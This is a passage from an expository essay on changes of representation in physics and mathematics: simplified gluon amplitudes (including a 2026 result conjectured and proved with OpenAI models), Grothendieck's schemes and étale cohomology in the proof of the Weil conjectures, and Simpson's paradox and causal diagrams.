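Suppose gluons 1 and 2 collide head-on with equal energies. Then ⟨12⟩ and ⟨34⟩ each have a size equal to the total energy. The size of each of the other two brackets is the total energy times sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between incoming gluon 2 and outgoing gluon 3. The energies cancel, and squaring the size of the amplitude leaves 1/sin⁴(θ/2). Ernest Rutherford's formula for alpha particles bouncing off atomic nuclei depends on the angle in the same way. Going from four gluons to six only adds two brackets to the denominator.

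Parke and Taylor had guessed the general formula. Frits Berends and Walter Giele proved it soon afterwards with a recursion that builds an amplitude from results for smaller groups of gluons. Their method is equivalent to adding up the diagrams, but it reuses partial sums.

### Why the diagrams are so long

A gluon has only two helicities, but Feynman's rules describe its polarisation with a vector of four numbers, which is partly arbitrary. Adding a multiple of the gluon's momentum to this vector changes the individual diagrams but not their sum. In spinor variables, the person calculating makes this choice by picking a "reference spinor" for each gluon. A single diagram therefore has no definite physical value, and much of its formula consists of terms that other diagrams cancel.

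Turok explains that physicists put up with this because Feynman's rules make it obvious that particles interact at particular points in space and time and that probabilities add up to one. Making both facts obvious requires a lot of redundancy in the intermediate steps.

In quantum electrodynamics, the redundancy of Feynman diagrams was worth accepting because their lines and vertices helped Dyson locate the infinities. Those infinities come from closed loops, which tree diagrams don't have, so a physicist calculating a gluon amplitude at tree level has to deal with the redundancy without getting that benefit. The diagrams and the Parke–Taylor formula are informationally equivalent for the amplitudes that both describe, but the formula takes far less computation.

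### Recursion relations and the amplituhedron

In 2005 Ruth Britto, Freddy Cachazo, Bo Feng and Edward Witten showed how to build tree amplitudes out of smaller amplitudes, with no diagrams at all. Their method starts by choosing two gluons, *i* and *j*, and shifting their spinors by an adjustable complex number *z*:

λ̃ᵢ → λ̃ᵢ + zλ̃ⱼ and λⱼ → λⱼ − zλᵢ

Both gluons stay massless and the total momentum stays the same, so the result is still an amplitude, but it now depends on *z*. It becomes infinite only at certain values of *z*. At each of these, the gluons fall into two groups, and the momentum passing between the groups is one that a real gluon could have. The amplitude there breaks up into the amplitudes of the two groups. If a function of this kind shrinks to zero as *z* grows, a standard theorem of complex analysis recovers the whole function from its infinities. Setting *z* back to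 zero gives

A = Σ A(left) × A(right) / P²

The sum covers every way of dividing the gluons that puts *i* and *j* in different groups, and both helicities of the gluon passing between the groups. P is the original momentum passing between them. Repeating this process builds every tree amplitude from three-gluon amplitudes.

Every ingredient is an amplitude for massless gluons, so the arbitrary choices of polarisation disappear, although the momenta are complex. Some redundancy returns in another form, because individual terms can become infinite at momenta where nothing physical happens. These infinities cancel only in the sum, as Mazzucchelli (2026) explains in *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes*. Diagrams with loops need further techniques, some of which physicists now use routinely to predict collider results.

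In 2013, Nima Arkani-Hamed and Jaroslav Trnka introduced the amplituhedron, a geometric region in an abstract space, which removed the false infinities in one special theory. The region determines an expression that gives the amplitude and becomes infinite only on the region's boundaries. Using the recursion corresponds to cutting the region into pieces, and the false infinities lie on the cuts. Similarly, a quadrilateral can be cut into two triangles along either diagonal, but neither diagonal is an edge of the quadrilateral.

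The amplituhedron applies to planar N = 4 super Yang–Mills theory, a more symmetric relative of the theory of the strong force. Mazzucchelli notes that it does not describe the amplitudes of the real theory in general. For loops, it gives only the expression that physicists must then integrate, and the integration can be the harder part. The amplituhedron is a deeper change of representation than the recursion because it replaces particles meeting at points with a shape, but so far it covers less.

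### The 2026 result on amplitudes presumed to be zero

Physicists had often assumed that tree amplitudes with a single minus gluon are always zero. The standard argument relies on the freedom to choose reference spinors. If gluon 1 is the minus gluon, one can use its λ as the reference spinor for every plus gluon. The product of any two polarisation vectors is then zero, so each of the *n* vectors has to be multiplied by a momentum. But a tree diagram supplies at most *n* − 2 momenta, which is too few, so the amplitude is zero.

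In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues point out a gap in this argument. With that choice of reference spinor, the polarisation vector of a plus gluon *a* has ⟨1a⟩ in its denominator, so the choice is not allowed when ⟨1a⟩ is zero. They show that the amplitude can be nonzero in what they call the half-collinear regime, where all the angle brackets vanish but the square brackets do not.

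This can't happen in ordinary spacetime, where the two kinds of bracket vanish together. It requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions and two space dimensions, so the result doesn't change any predictions for collider experiments. The physicists are interested in the structure of the theory. In self-dual Yang–Mills theory, a restricted version of the theory of gluons, the classical equations have a rich set of solutions, but the tree amplitudes had seemed almost trivial. The new amplitudes may explain this mismatch.

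Once the standard factors are removed, the amplitude depends only on the signs of square brackets. If s(i,j) is +1 or −1 according to the sign of [ij], the amplitude for three gluons is s(1,2), and for four it is

½ [s(2,3) s(4,1) + s(1,2) s(3,4)]

Five gluons need 8 terms and six need 32. But the formulas become much shorter if the minus gluon comes in and decays into all the others. The four-gluon amplitude is then

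½ [s(1,2) + s(2,3)] × ½ [s(3,4) + s(4,1)]

The two four-gluon formulas differ by ¼ [s(1,2) − s(2,3)] [s(3,4) − s(4,1)], so they agree unless the signs differ within both pairs. That cannot happen in the decay region. Each λ̃ can be written as an energy multiplied by (1, *y*), where the number *y* describes the direction. Conservation of momentum makes gluon 1's *y* a weighted average of the *y* values of gluons 2, 3 and 4. If s(1,2) and s(2,3) differ, gluon 2's *y* lies between those of gluons 1 and 3. Gluons 2 and 3 are then on the same side of the average, so gluon 4 must be on the other side, which makes s(3,4) and s(4,1) equal. Outside the decay region, the signs can differ within both pairs, and the product formula then gives zero although the amplitude is −1.

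For *n* gluons in the decay region, the amplitude is the product, for every *m* from 2 to *n* − 1, of the factors

½ [s(m, m+1) + s(1, 2…m)]

Here s(1, 2…m) is the sign of the square bracket between gluon 1 and the sum of the λ̃s of gluons 2 to *m*. Each factor is +1 or −1 if its two signs agree and 0 if they do not, so a single disagreement makes the amplitude zero. For six gluons, four factors replace the 32 terms.

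The proof starts from a recursion that sums the contributions from every way of dividing the outgoing gluons into consecutive groups. In the decay region, another argument about weighted averages shows that any division containing a group of two or more gluons contributes nothing. Only the division into single gluons remains, and conservation of momentum turns that term into the short formula.

### What people chose and what the models added

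Three of the five co-authors, Andrew Strominger, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara, had suspected that these amplitudes were not always zero, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). Guevara had worked out a very complicated expression for them that the three could not simplify. They tried ChatGPT in the spring of 2025, and Strominger recalls that it "just fumbled". In early 2026 they tried again with GPT-5.2 Pro, a newer language model from OpenAI, together with Alex Lupsasca, a physicist who had joined the company. The work was divided roughly as follows:

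| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Finding the gap in the standard argument | People |
| Choosing spinor variables and the half-collinear regime | People |
| Calculating the long formulas for three to six gluons | People, by hand |
| Choosing the decay region | Probably GPT-5.2 Pro, with people |
| Shortening the formulas for three to six gluons | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Conjecturing the formula for any number | GPT-5.2 Pro |
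| Proving it | An internal OpenAI model |
| Checking the result | People |

It is uncertain who chose the decay region. Guevara and colleagues credit the models only with the general formula and its proof. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) also credits GPT-5.2 Pro with shortening the formulas, but does not mention who chose the region. Krys, who wrote his doctoral thesis on amplitudes of this kind, concludes in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* from the paper and Lupsasca's posts that the model helped to identify it. Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics* (2026), based on an interview with Lupsasca, also credits the model with finding the simplifying case, though it confuses that case with the half-collinear regime. Both accounts rely on Lupsasca, who works for OpenAI, and the company had not released the conversation with the model when Krys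 wrote.

The short formula is false outside the region, so whoever chose the region contributed part of the change of representation. The half-collinear regime was a bigger step because it reopened a settled question, and it is clearer who deserves credit for it. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a commentary from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, attributes that step to the physicists and traces it to earlier work by Witten and others. Krys later asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to find the flaw in the textbook argument, and it succeeded only after he gave it a hint.

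The internal model worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The physicists then spent a week checking the calculations by hand. They also confirmed that the formula behaves correctly when one gluon's energy goes to zero, as a general theorem requires. A separate calculation in a curved spacetime, *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS₄* (2026), recovered one term of the expected amplitude. Because of these checks, nobody has to rely on the model's judgement or the formula's elegance.

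The discovery followed the same path as Parke and Taylor's, from small cases to a guess and then a proof. Arkani-Hamed, who was not involved, said he had long thought computers might be able to automate the search for simple formulas. It is hard to know how much longer people would have needed. Strominger said they might have found a trick the next day, or never. Guevara and colleagues acknowledge that an even simpler formula may exist in other variables.

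AI can also do hard calculations in this field without a new representation. In August 2026 Claude calculated a six-particle amplitude in the planar N = 4 theory to nine loops, one more than people had managed. It used a method that Lance Dixon and colleagues had already developed, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Claude Completes Nine-Loop Calculation of Scattering Amplitudes in Just Days*.

A follow-up on gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, gives better evidence that a model can find a new form on its own. The physicists gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it to construct the corresponding amplitudes for gravity. It did so with the directed matrix-tree theorem, which replaces a sum over tree-shaped graphs with a single determinant. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) calls the technique "beautiful and surprising". The gluon paper had already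 supplied the question and the half-collinear regime. But gravity obeys different rules, and Krys thinks the extension would have taken leading researchers weeks or months. According to Latent Space, the model's part took less than three days, and the physicists spent another three weeks checking it.

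## Categories, schemes and the Weil conjectures

In 1949 the French mathematician André Weil conjectured rules about how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems. Nobody proved the last of them until 1973. In the meantime, Alexander Grothendieck and his colleagues rewrote algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that polynomial equations define, largely in the language of categories. The rewriting took thousands of pages, which raises the question of how much of it the proofs needed.

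### Categories, functors and natural transformations

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. If one arrow goes from A to B and another from B to C, they combine into an arrow from A to C. In a chain of three arrows, combining either neighbouring pair first gives the same result. Every object also has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it combines with unchanged. Sets and the functions between them form a category, and so do shapes and the continuous maps between them.

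A functor translates one category into another. It assigns each object and arrow in the first category an object or arrow, respectively, in the second. Identity arrows go to identity arrows, and translating the combination of two arrows gives the same result as combining their translations. Some functors reverse the direction of every arrow.

In *General Theory of Natural Equivalences*, Eilenberg and MacLane (1945) introduced categories and functors to define what makes a correspondence "natural". Mathematicians already used the word for correspondences that did not depend on an arbitrary choice, but they had no precise definition. The paper's opening example is a vector space and its dual, which consists of the linear functions from the space to the real numbers. If the space is finite-dimensional, its dual has the same dimension, so the two can be matched up, but only after choosing a basis.

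The choice of basis matters even in one dimension. Suppose one person picks the basis vector *e* and matches it with the linear function *f* that has the value 1 at *e*. Someone who picks 2*e* instead matches 2*e* with *f*/2, which has the value 1 there, and therefore matches *e* with *f*/4. Matching a space with the dual of its dual, by contrast, requires no choice, because each vector *x* corresponds to the instruction "take a linear function and evaluate it at *x*".

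A natural transformation from a functor F to a functor G supplies an arrow t(A) from F(A) to G(A) for every object A. For every arrow *f* from A to B, the two routes from F(A) to G(B) must agree:

t(B) F(f) = G(f) t(A)

The matching with the double dual passes this test, and Eilenberg and MacLane showed that no matching with the dual can. They had run into the problem in topology, where naturality turned out to be exactly the condition they needed to carry a correspondence through a limiting process. They considered the category itself "essentially an auxiliary" concept, needed only so that functors had a source and a target.

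### Why a disc has no retraction onto its edge

A retraction of a disc onto its boundary circle is a continuous map that sends every point of the disc to the circle and leaves every point of the circle in place. To show that no such map exists, take a functor H that assigns to each shape a group recording its loops. For the circle this group is the integers, because a loop can wind round any number of times in either direction. For the disc it contains only 0, because every loop in a disc can be shrunk to a point.

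Now suppose that a retraction exists. Placing the circle inside the disc and then applying the retraction brings every point of the circle back to itself, so the combination is the circle's identity arrow. The functor turns this into

integers → 0 → integers

and the combination must be the identity map on the integers, which sends 1 to 1. But the first map sends 1 to 0 and the second sends 0 to 0. So there is no retraction.

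Topologists had proved this decades before 1945 without needing the word "functor". The advantage of using a functor is that the proof assumes very little about the objects. The same argument works for a solid ball and its surface if closed surfaces replace the loops. The objects don't even have to be shapes in the ordinary sense, provided someone can construct a suitable functor for them, and constructing one was the hard part of Weil's problem.

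### Counting points over 5 and 25 elements

A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The field of 5 elements consists of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and after every calculation one keeps only the remainder on division by 5, so 3 × 4 = 2. Its squares are 0, 1 and 4. To find the points of the curve y² = x³ + x + 1, one can try every *x*:

| x | x³ + x + 1 | y |
|---|---|---|
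| 0 | 1 | 1 or 4 |
| 1 | 3 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1 or 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 or 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 or 3 |

That makes eight points, and geometers add one "at infinity", which makes nine.

The field of 25 elements contains these five numbers and twenty more, much as the complex numbers contain the real ones. There is no need to try all 25. German number theorists had found by the mid-1930s that for a curve of this kind over a field of *q* elements, two numbers *a* and *b* with *ab* = *q* give the count over every larger field. Over the field of *q*ⁿ elements, the number of points is

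Nₙ = 1 + qⁿ − (aⁿ + bⁿ)

Here 9 = 1 + 5 − (a + b), so a + b = −3. It follows that

a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab = 9 − 10 = −1

and N₂ = 1 + 25 + 1 = 27. Part of the increase is easy to see. Over 5 elements, *x* = 1 gave no points because 3 was not a square, but in the larger field 3 has two square roots. The same method gives 108 points over the field of 125 elements.

The numbers *a* and *b* are (−3 ± i√11)/2, and each has size √5. Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that the size is always √q. In the modern version of his proof given by Milne (2015), in *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields*, the expression

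m² − (a + b)mn + qn²

is the degree of a map from the curve to itself, for any whole numbers *m* and *n*. A degree cannot be negative. If *a* and *b* were two different real numbers, some choice of *m* and *n* would make the expression negative. So they are either equal or complex conjugates, and since their product is *q*, each has size √q. The number of points therefore never differs from qⁿ + 1 by more than 2√(qⁿ).

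### What Weil conjectured

The complex solutions of the same equation, together with a point at infinity, form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A torus is in one piece, has two independent loops and encloses one hollow, so topologists assign it the Betti numbers 1, 2 and 1. The formula for Nₙ has the same pattern, with powers of one number (1), then of two (*a* and *b*), then of one (*q*).

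Weil conjectured that something similar holds in every dimension. Take a variety, meaning the set of solutions of some polynomial equations, with dimension *d* and no singular points such as corners or crossings. His conjectures were:

| Conjecture | Content |
|---|---|
| Rationality | Adding and subtracting the *n*-th powers of a finite list of numbers gives Nₙ for every *n* |
| Functional equation | If α is on the list, so is qᵈ/α |
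| Riemann hypothesis | The list divides into groups numbered *r* = 0 to 2*d*, and the numbers in group *r* have size q^(r/2) |
| Betti numbers | Group *r* has as many members as the *r*-th Betti number of the complex solutions |

Even-numbered groups add to the count and odd-numbered ones subtract from it. The conjecture about Betti numbers applies when the equations come from reducing ones with algebraic-number coefficients modulo a prime, and it allows exceptions at finitely many primes.

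Weil had already proved the case of curves, which he announced in 1940 while in a French military prison. He had to rewrite the foundations of algebraic geometry to complete that proof. For higher dimensions he had only examples. *Numbers of Solutions of Equations in Finite Fields* counts the solutions of equations that set a sum of multiples of *n*-th powers equal to zero. Pierre Dolbeault told Weil the Betti numbers of the corresponding complex varieties, and they agreed with his calculations. Weil modestly introduced the article as an exposition containing "nothing new" except perhaps its presentation, so one reviewer took it for a survey of known results.

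A topological theorem that Solomon Lefschetz proved in the 1920s would explain the pattern. It gives the number of points that a map from a space to itself leaves fixed. The theorem uses cohomology, a functor that assigns to a space a series of vector spaces H⁰, H¹, H² and so on, whose dimensions are the Betti numbers. The map acts on each vector space as a matrix, and the trace of that matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues. To count the fixed points, one adds the traces for H⁰, H² and so on, and subtracts those for H¹, H³ and so on.

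The Frobenius map raises every coordinate of a point to the power *q*. It fixes a point exactly when all the coordinates lie in the field of *q* elements. Applying it *n* times fixes exactly the points over the field of *qⁿ* elements, so counting solutions is the same as counting fixed points. The eigenvalues of the *n*-fold map are the *n*-th powers of those of the Frobenius map. If Lefschetz's theorem held here, Weil's formula would follow, with the eigenvalues as its list of numbers.

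McLarty (2003), in *The Rising Sea*, credits Weil with sketching this strategy in 1949. Milne points out that no cohomology groups appear in Weil's article, though Weil certainly knew of the explanation. The article supports Milne, since it goes no further than Betti numbers and a related intersection number. Jean-Pierre Serre explained the conjectures to Grothendieck in terms of cohomology around 1955, and Grothendieck later said that they could have captured his interest only in those terms.

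The strategy needed a cohomology that did not exist. Ordinary topology works with small regions, but nothing joins the points of a variety over a finite field. Geometers did have the Zariski topology, in which removing the solutions of further equations leaves an open set. But on a curve this removes only finitely many points, so any two nonempty open sets overlap almost everywhere, and they are too large to cut a loop into short arcs.

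In the 1950s, Serre explained to Grothendieck another reason the usual theory could not be copied. Some curves over finite fields have so many maps to themselves, combining in such a complicated way, that these maps cannot act on a two-dimensional space with rational or real coefficients. But H¹ of such a curve has to be two-dimensional, so the missing cohomology would need some other kind of coefficients.

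### From varieties to schemes

Before Grothendieck, a geometer chose a number system and then looked at the points whose coordinates lay in it. Grothendieck started from a ring, a system in which one can add, subtract and multiply but not necessarily divide. Its scheme is a space whose points are the ring's prime ideals. Quanta Magazine's *How Alexander Grothendieck Revolutionized 20th-Century Mathematics* (2026) explains this with the integers. The multiples of 5 form a prime ideal, because a product of two integers is a multiple of 5 only if one of them is. The multiples of 6 do not, because 2 × 3 is a multiple of 6 but neither 2 nor 3 is. So the scheme of the integers has one point for each prime number, and one more for the ideal that contains only 0.

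The elements of the ring then behave like functions on this space. The value of 12 at the point for 5 is 2, its remainder on division by 5, and its value at the points for 2 and 3 is 0. Near the point for 5, fractions whose denominators are not divisible by 5 also count as functions. A sheaf records which functions are defined on each part of the space. Larger schemes come from gluing such pieces together.

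For the curve above, the ring consists of polynomials in *x* and *y* with integer coefficients, with y² set equal to x³ + x + 1. Its scheme contains the curve over the field of 5 elements, the field of 7 elements, and so on for every prime. It also contains a curve over the rational numbers, which becomes the torus when complex coordinates are allowed. Grothendieck called this a "magical fan". Weil's conjecture about Betti numbers compares a count over a finite field with a shape over the complex numbers, and both come from the same scheme.

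Several people had come close to the idea. In a Paris lecture before the Second World War, Wolfgang Krull treated the prime ideals of any ring as points, and his expert audience laughed at him. Pierre Cartier later proposed a definition equivalent to Grothendieck's but left it out of his dissertation to keep the preliminaries short. Serre told McLarty that no one invented schemes, and that Grothendieck's originality lay in believing the definition could work for every ring. Serre had thought the rings should meet some conditions.

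Allowing every ring means accepting strange objects. The line y = 0 touches the parabola y = x² at a single point. Combining the equations gives x² = 0, which older geometry reduced to x = 0. The corresponding scheme keeps a ring in which x² is zero but x is not, and so records that the line meets the parabola twice at the same place. But x is now a "function" that has the value 0 at the scheme's only point and still differs from the zero function. McLarty quotes the geometer David Mumford, who in 1966 called this the aspect of schemes "which was most scandalous". Mathematicians had to get used to these new basic objects before they could see their uses, as they had with negative lengths in the 17th century.

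### From open sets to covering maps

Schemes gave Weil's spaces a proper definition, but they still had the Zariski topology. Grothendieck had meanwhile worked out what cohomology requires of a topology. In the early 1950s mathematicians calculated the cohomology of spaces from sheaves, and they had a similar-looking theory for groups that used a different construction. Henri Cartan and Eilenberg wrote a book to unify the subject but had to leave out spaces, where it had begun. In a 1957 paper Grothendieck studied how sheaves relate to one another and ignored what they are made of. He listed properties of a category that are enough to construct cohomology, and proved that the sheaves on any space form a category with those properties. Mathematicians still had to find the right sheaves for Weil's problem. *La variable complexe* quotes Grothendieck telling the International Congress of Mathematicians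 in 1958 that the cohomology for this problem needed "a completely different approach".

Grothendieck had found one that spring. *McLarty on Grothendieck's Buffalo Lectures* dates the idea to a talk Serre gave on 21 April 1958. Serre was studying objects that should look simple over small open sets but don't, because Zariski's open sets are too large. He made them simple by pulling them back along a covering map.

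The complex plane without 0 shows why this works. A loop around the missing point cannot shrink to a point. One can detect this by covering the plane with small overlapping regions, as ordinary topology does, or by using the map that squares each number. Every *z* in this plane has two square roots, *w* and −*w*. If *z* goes once round 0, a square root that follows it continuously goes only halfway round, from *w* to −*w*, and its failure to return to the start reveals the loop. Squaring is a polynomial operation, so the same method works over any finite field where 2 ≠ 0.

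Étale maps are algebraic maps that, like this one away from 0, neither fold nor branch. Grothendieck let them take over the role of open sets. Ordinary open sets are a special case, because each comes with a map that places it inside the space. He noticed that the theory of sheaves uses very little about coverings:

- every space covers itself
- if one covers each member of a covering, the result is a covering of the original space
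- a covering of a space gives a covering of anything that maps into that space

With these rules, as Milne puts it, the sheaf theory of 1957 carries over "almost word-for-word".

Grothendieck told Serre at the end of the talk that this would give Weil's cohomology in all dimensions. Serre had obtained only H¹ and was, he later recalled, "absolutely unconvinced". Little happened for a few years, because Grothendieck did not see how to start and had other work. At Harvard in 1961, Michael Artin asked Grothendieck whether he minded if Artin thought about it. Artin proved the first theorem and widened the class of coverings to the one mathematicians use now. He and Grothendieck then developed the theory in a seminar in 1963 and 1964.

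Artin also provided an independent check. Varieties over the complex numbers already have ordinary cohomology, and Artin proved that étale cohomology agrees with it for smooth varieties when the coefficients are finite. Mumford gives the example of a plane with two complex coordinates. It has four real dimensions, and with the origin removed it has the topology of a three-dimensional sphere. Artin found this sphere by algebra alone, in the third étale cohomology group.

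### What étale cohomology supplied

Étale cohomology behaves well only with finite coefficients, such as remainders modulo a power of a prime ℓ (2, 4, 8 and so on when ℓ is 2). Mathematicians take higher and higher powers of ℓ and use the limit to get coefficients in the ℓ-adic numbers. These avoid the obstacle Serre had found, provided ℓ is not the prime on which the finite field is built.

For the curve with nine points, H¹ is two-dimensional, and the Frobenius map acts on it with trace −3 and determinant 5, whichever ℓ one uses. Part of this can be checked directly for ℓ = 2. The points with y = 0 are given by the three roots of x³ + x + 1, which lie in the field of 125 elements. Together with the point at infinity, they form a group of four, which is a two-dimensional space over the field {0, 1}. Raising the roots to the fifth power permutes them in a cycle. Written as a matrix of 0s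 and 1s, this cycle has trace 1 and determinant 1, the remainders of −3 and 5 on division by 2. Working modulo 4, 8 and higher powers of 2 would determine the two numbers more precisely.

In 1964 Grothendieck proved a formula of this kind for every variety over a finite field. Lefschetz's theorem now held, so rationality followed, and a duality between Hʳ and H²ᵈ⁻ʳ gave the functional equation. The dimensions of the étale groups also agreed with the Betti numbers of the complex solutions. Mathematicians still had to show that the eigenvalues had the right sizes before they could identify these dimensions with the numbers in Weil's groups.

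Weil had realised early on that cohomology would not be enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The survey *Motifs* (2024) notes that he expected a cohomology theory with the usual formal properties to yield all his other conjectures. Lefschetz's theorem connects the point counts with eigenvalues but does not restrict how large the eigenvalues are.

### Dwork's shortcut and Deligne's detour

Bernard Dwork proved rationality in 1959, before étale cohomology was available. His elementary proof, published the following year, surprised most experts, who had thought that a cohomology theory was required. He used *p*-adic analysis, a form of calculus in which high powers of a prime *p* count as small. He put the point counts into a power series, wrote it as a quotient of two series that converge everywhere *p*-adically, and showed that the quotient must be a ratio of polynomials. Serre described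 the calculation as similar to Weil's from 1949, and added that Weil had tried to extend his own calculation and "had got nowhere".

Rationality could therefore be proved without the new language, and the experts had been wrong about what was blocking them. But Dwork's proof did not explain why the numbers fall into groups or how those groups relate to Betti numbers. Milne says the proof surprised everyone, but he still holds that a complete understanding requires cohomology. Dwork's success suggested that a *p*-adic cohomology should exist too, and Grothendieck and Pierre Berthelot constructed one between 1966 and 1974.

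Grothendieck first hoped to prove the Riemann hypothesis by reducing every variety to products of curves, but Serre found a counterexample. Around 1964, Grothendieck and Enrico Bombieri independently worked out another approach, which required a higher-dimensional version of the fact, used in Hasse's proof, that a certain quantity cannot be negative. Serre had already shown that an argument of this type works for complex varieties. Grothendieck formulated the missing statements as his standard conjectures, and in 1969 he called proving them one of the two most urgent tasks in algebraic geometry. The conjectures were still unproved, according to *Towards a fractal cohomology* (2017).

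His student Pierre Deligne found a way around them. Deligne was interested in automorphic forms, a part of number theory that then seemed remote from geometry, and there he came across a 1939 paper by Robert Rankin. Rankin had improved an estimate by studying a series whose terms are squares and therefore never negative. If we know where the whole of such a series becomes infinite, a theorem of Edmund Landau lets us bound each of its factors.

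Deligne placed the variety in a family, with one variety for each point of a line, and looked at how the middle cohomology group Hᵈ varies along the line. In place of Rankin's squares he used 2*k* copies of this group multiplied together, which again makes every term non-negative. Grothendieck's formula told him where the resulting series becomes infinite. For an eigenvalue α of the Frobenius map this leads to

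|α|²ᵏ ≤ q^(kd + 1), or |α| ≤ q^(d/2 + 1/(2k))

This holds for every *k*, and the extra 1/(2*k*) tends to 0 as *k* grows, so |α| is at most q^(d/2). The functional equation pairs α with qᵈ/α, which satisfies the same bound, so |α| is also at least q^(d/2).

Deligne first saw how to do this for certain hypersurfaces, which are varieties given by a single equation, and that gave him confidence that he could handle the general case. In a 2013 conversation with Timothy Gowers, he said that following both subjects had been crucial, and he emphatically agreed that knowing both had been good luck.

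Grothendieck compared his way of working to a rising sea, which surrounds a problem with general theory until it dissolves, while others crack it open with a hammer and chisel. In a letter quoted in The Big Questions' *The Generalist* (2014), a correspondent asked him whether he had realised around 1968 to 1970 that this approach was "powerless" against such questions in number theory. Deligne's proof, which did not use the standard conjectures, lends the suspicion some support because its decisive idea came from outside the programme. But the proof still needed the new cohomology. Deligne applied his idea to étale cohomology groups, and he said that Grothendieck's theory gave the information he needed about infinities "quite easily".

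### Whether the abstraction was empty

People have called category theory empty from the start. According to nLab's *References on category theory*, a journal first rejected Eilenberg and MacLane's paper as having no content. Grothendieck's 1957 paper expanded a few pages of existing definitions into 102 pages of category theory, which many readers thought was far too much for the problem. He and Jean Dieudonné then expanded an 80-page paper by Serre into about a thousand pages on schemes. The geometer Miles Reid, who was critical of what followed, conceded that Grothendieck "can't necessarily be blamed", since his own use of categories had solved problems.

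The complaint is fair for the disc, where functors tidy up a proof that topologists already had. It is much weaker for étale cohomology. McLarty answers that Grothendieck's generality simplified the subject because it kept only the features that matter. Euler's letters for the Königsberg bridges helped in a similar way, by leaving out the streets. The order of events supports McLarty. Grothendieck had Weil's conjectures in mind when he wrote his 1957 paper, but he did not yet know that coverings would replace open sets. Because he had not tied his general results to open sets, he could later use them with coverings without proving them again.

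Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Quanta Magazine that most of the arguments are very straightforward once everything is in place, and that Grothendieck "found us the highway". The traveller in Waszek's comparison crosses the river to an existing road, but Grothendieck and his colleagues had to build most of theirs. The effort makes sense only because so many people have used that road since. Milne writes that today's specialists can hardly imagine working without étale cohomology.

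But not every level of the construction was necessary. Grothendieck preferred to work with toposes, categories of sheaves as large as the universe of all sets, because they made the theory more unified. Deligne told McLarty that their size is inessential and that small systems of coverings can serve the same technical purpose.

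## Causal diagrams and the paradoxes of statistical adjustment

In the 1980s British doctors compared open surgery for kidney stones with a newer treatment, percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon reaches the stone through a small puncture in the back. They counted a treatment as successful if, after three months, the stones had gone or measured less than 2 mm. According to *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (1986), open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients and the puncture method in 289 of 350. But the order reverses if we separate the patients by the size of their stones:

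| | Open surgery | Puncture method |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

The arithmetic is correct. Both methods succeeded less often with large stones, and three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of the puncture patients. Still, it is not obvious what a patient should do. Someone who trusted every row would choose open surgery if told that the stone was small or that it was large, but would choose the puncture method if told nothing about its size.

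Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* traces it to papers by Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903, although it is named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. The computer scientist Judea Pearl recounts the later history in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013). Simpson noticed that the sensible interpretation of such figures depends on the story behind them. In 1981 Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed that, with the same numbers, it can be right to use the separate tables in a medical setting and the combined table in an agricultural one. The counts alone therefore can't determine which to use. They considered explaining the difference in terms of causes, but decided against it because the concept did not seem well defined.

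### Seeing and setting

The expression P(success | open surgery) stands for the success rate among patients who had open surgery, which is 78%. For patients with small stones, P(success | open surgery, small) is 93%. Both figures are right, but a patient choosing a treatment needs to know how often open surgery would succeed if doctors gave it to everyone.

Standard probability notation uses the same symbol whether people observed a value or brought it about, so it cannot distinguish the two. Pearl points out that it cannot even express that a treatment does not change a patient's sex. If men choose the treatment more often than women, P(male | treated) is greater than P(male), just as it would be if the treatment turned women into men.

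### From path analysis to the do-operator

The American geneticist Sewall Wright had tried to bring causes into statistics long before. In his path analysis, which he set out in 1921, each arrow stands for a direct influence and has a number for its strength. If we scale all the variables to the same spread and the influences simply add up, we can find the correlation between two variables by multiplying the numbers along each path that connects them and adding the results. Suppose that income influences exercise with strength 0.5 and health with strength 0.6, while exercise influences health with strength 0.1. The correlation between exercise and health is then

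0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

and three quarters of it comes from income. Wright did not claim to find the arrows in the data. He combined measured correlations with whatever he knew about the causes, or worked out what a guess about them would imply.

Economists and social scientists turned similar ideas into systems of equations, but many statisticians could not say what the coefficients meant in terms of probabilities, so they distrusted the equations.

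Pearl came to graphs from artificial intelligence. In the 1980s he developed Bayesian networks, which let a program reason from uncertain evidence without storing every combination of facts. A complete table of probabilities for 20 yes-or-no variables has more than a million entries. If each variable depends directly on at most three others, 160 numbers are enough, because the probability of any combination is a product with one factor for each variable. For the kidney stones, the product is

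P(size) × P(treatment | size) × P(success | size, treatment)

The arrows in such a network need not be causal. P(treatment) × P(size | treatment) equals the product of the first two factors, so an arrow from treatment to size would fit equally well.

In *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995), Pearl gave the arrows a stronger meaning. Each variable has its own mechanism, which sets its value based on chance and the variables whose arrows point to it. Intervening on a variable replaces its mechanism and leaves the others unchanged. The economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold had suggested in 1960 that an intervention amounts to striking out one equation. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proposed a graphical account in 1993, and Pearl credits them with inspiring much of his work.

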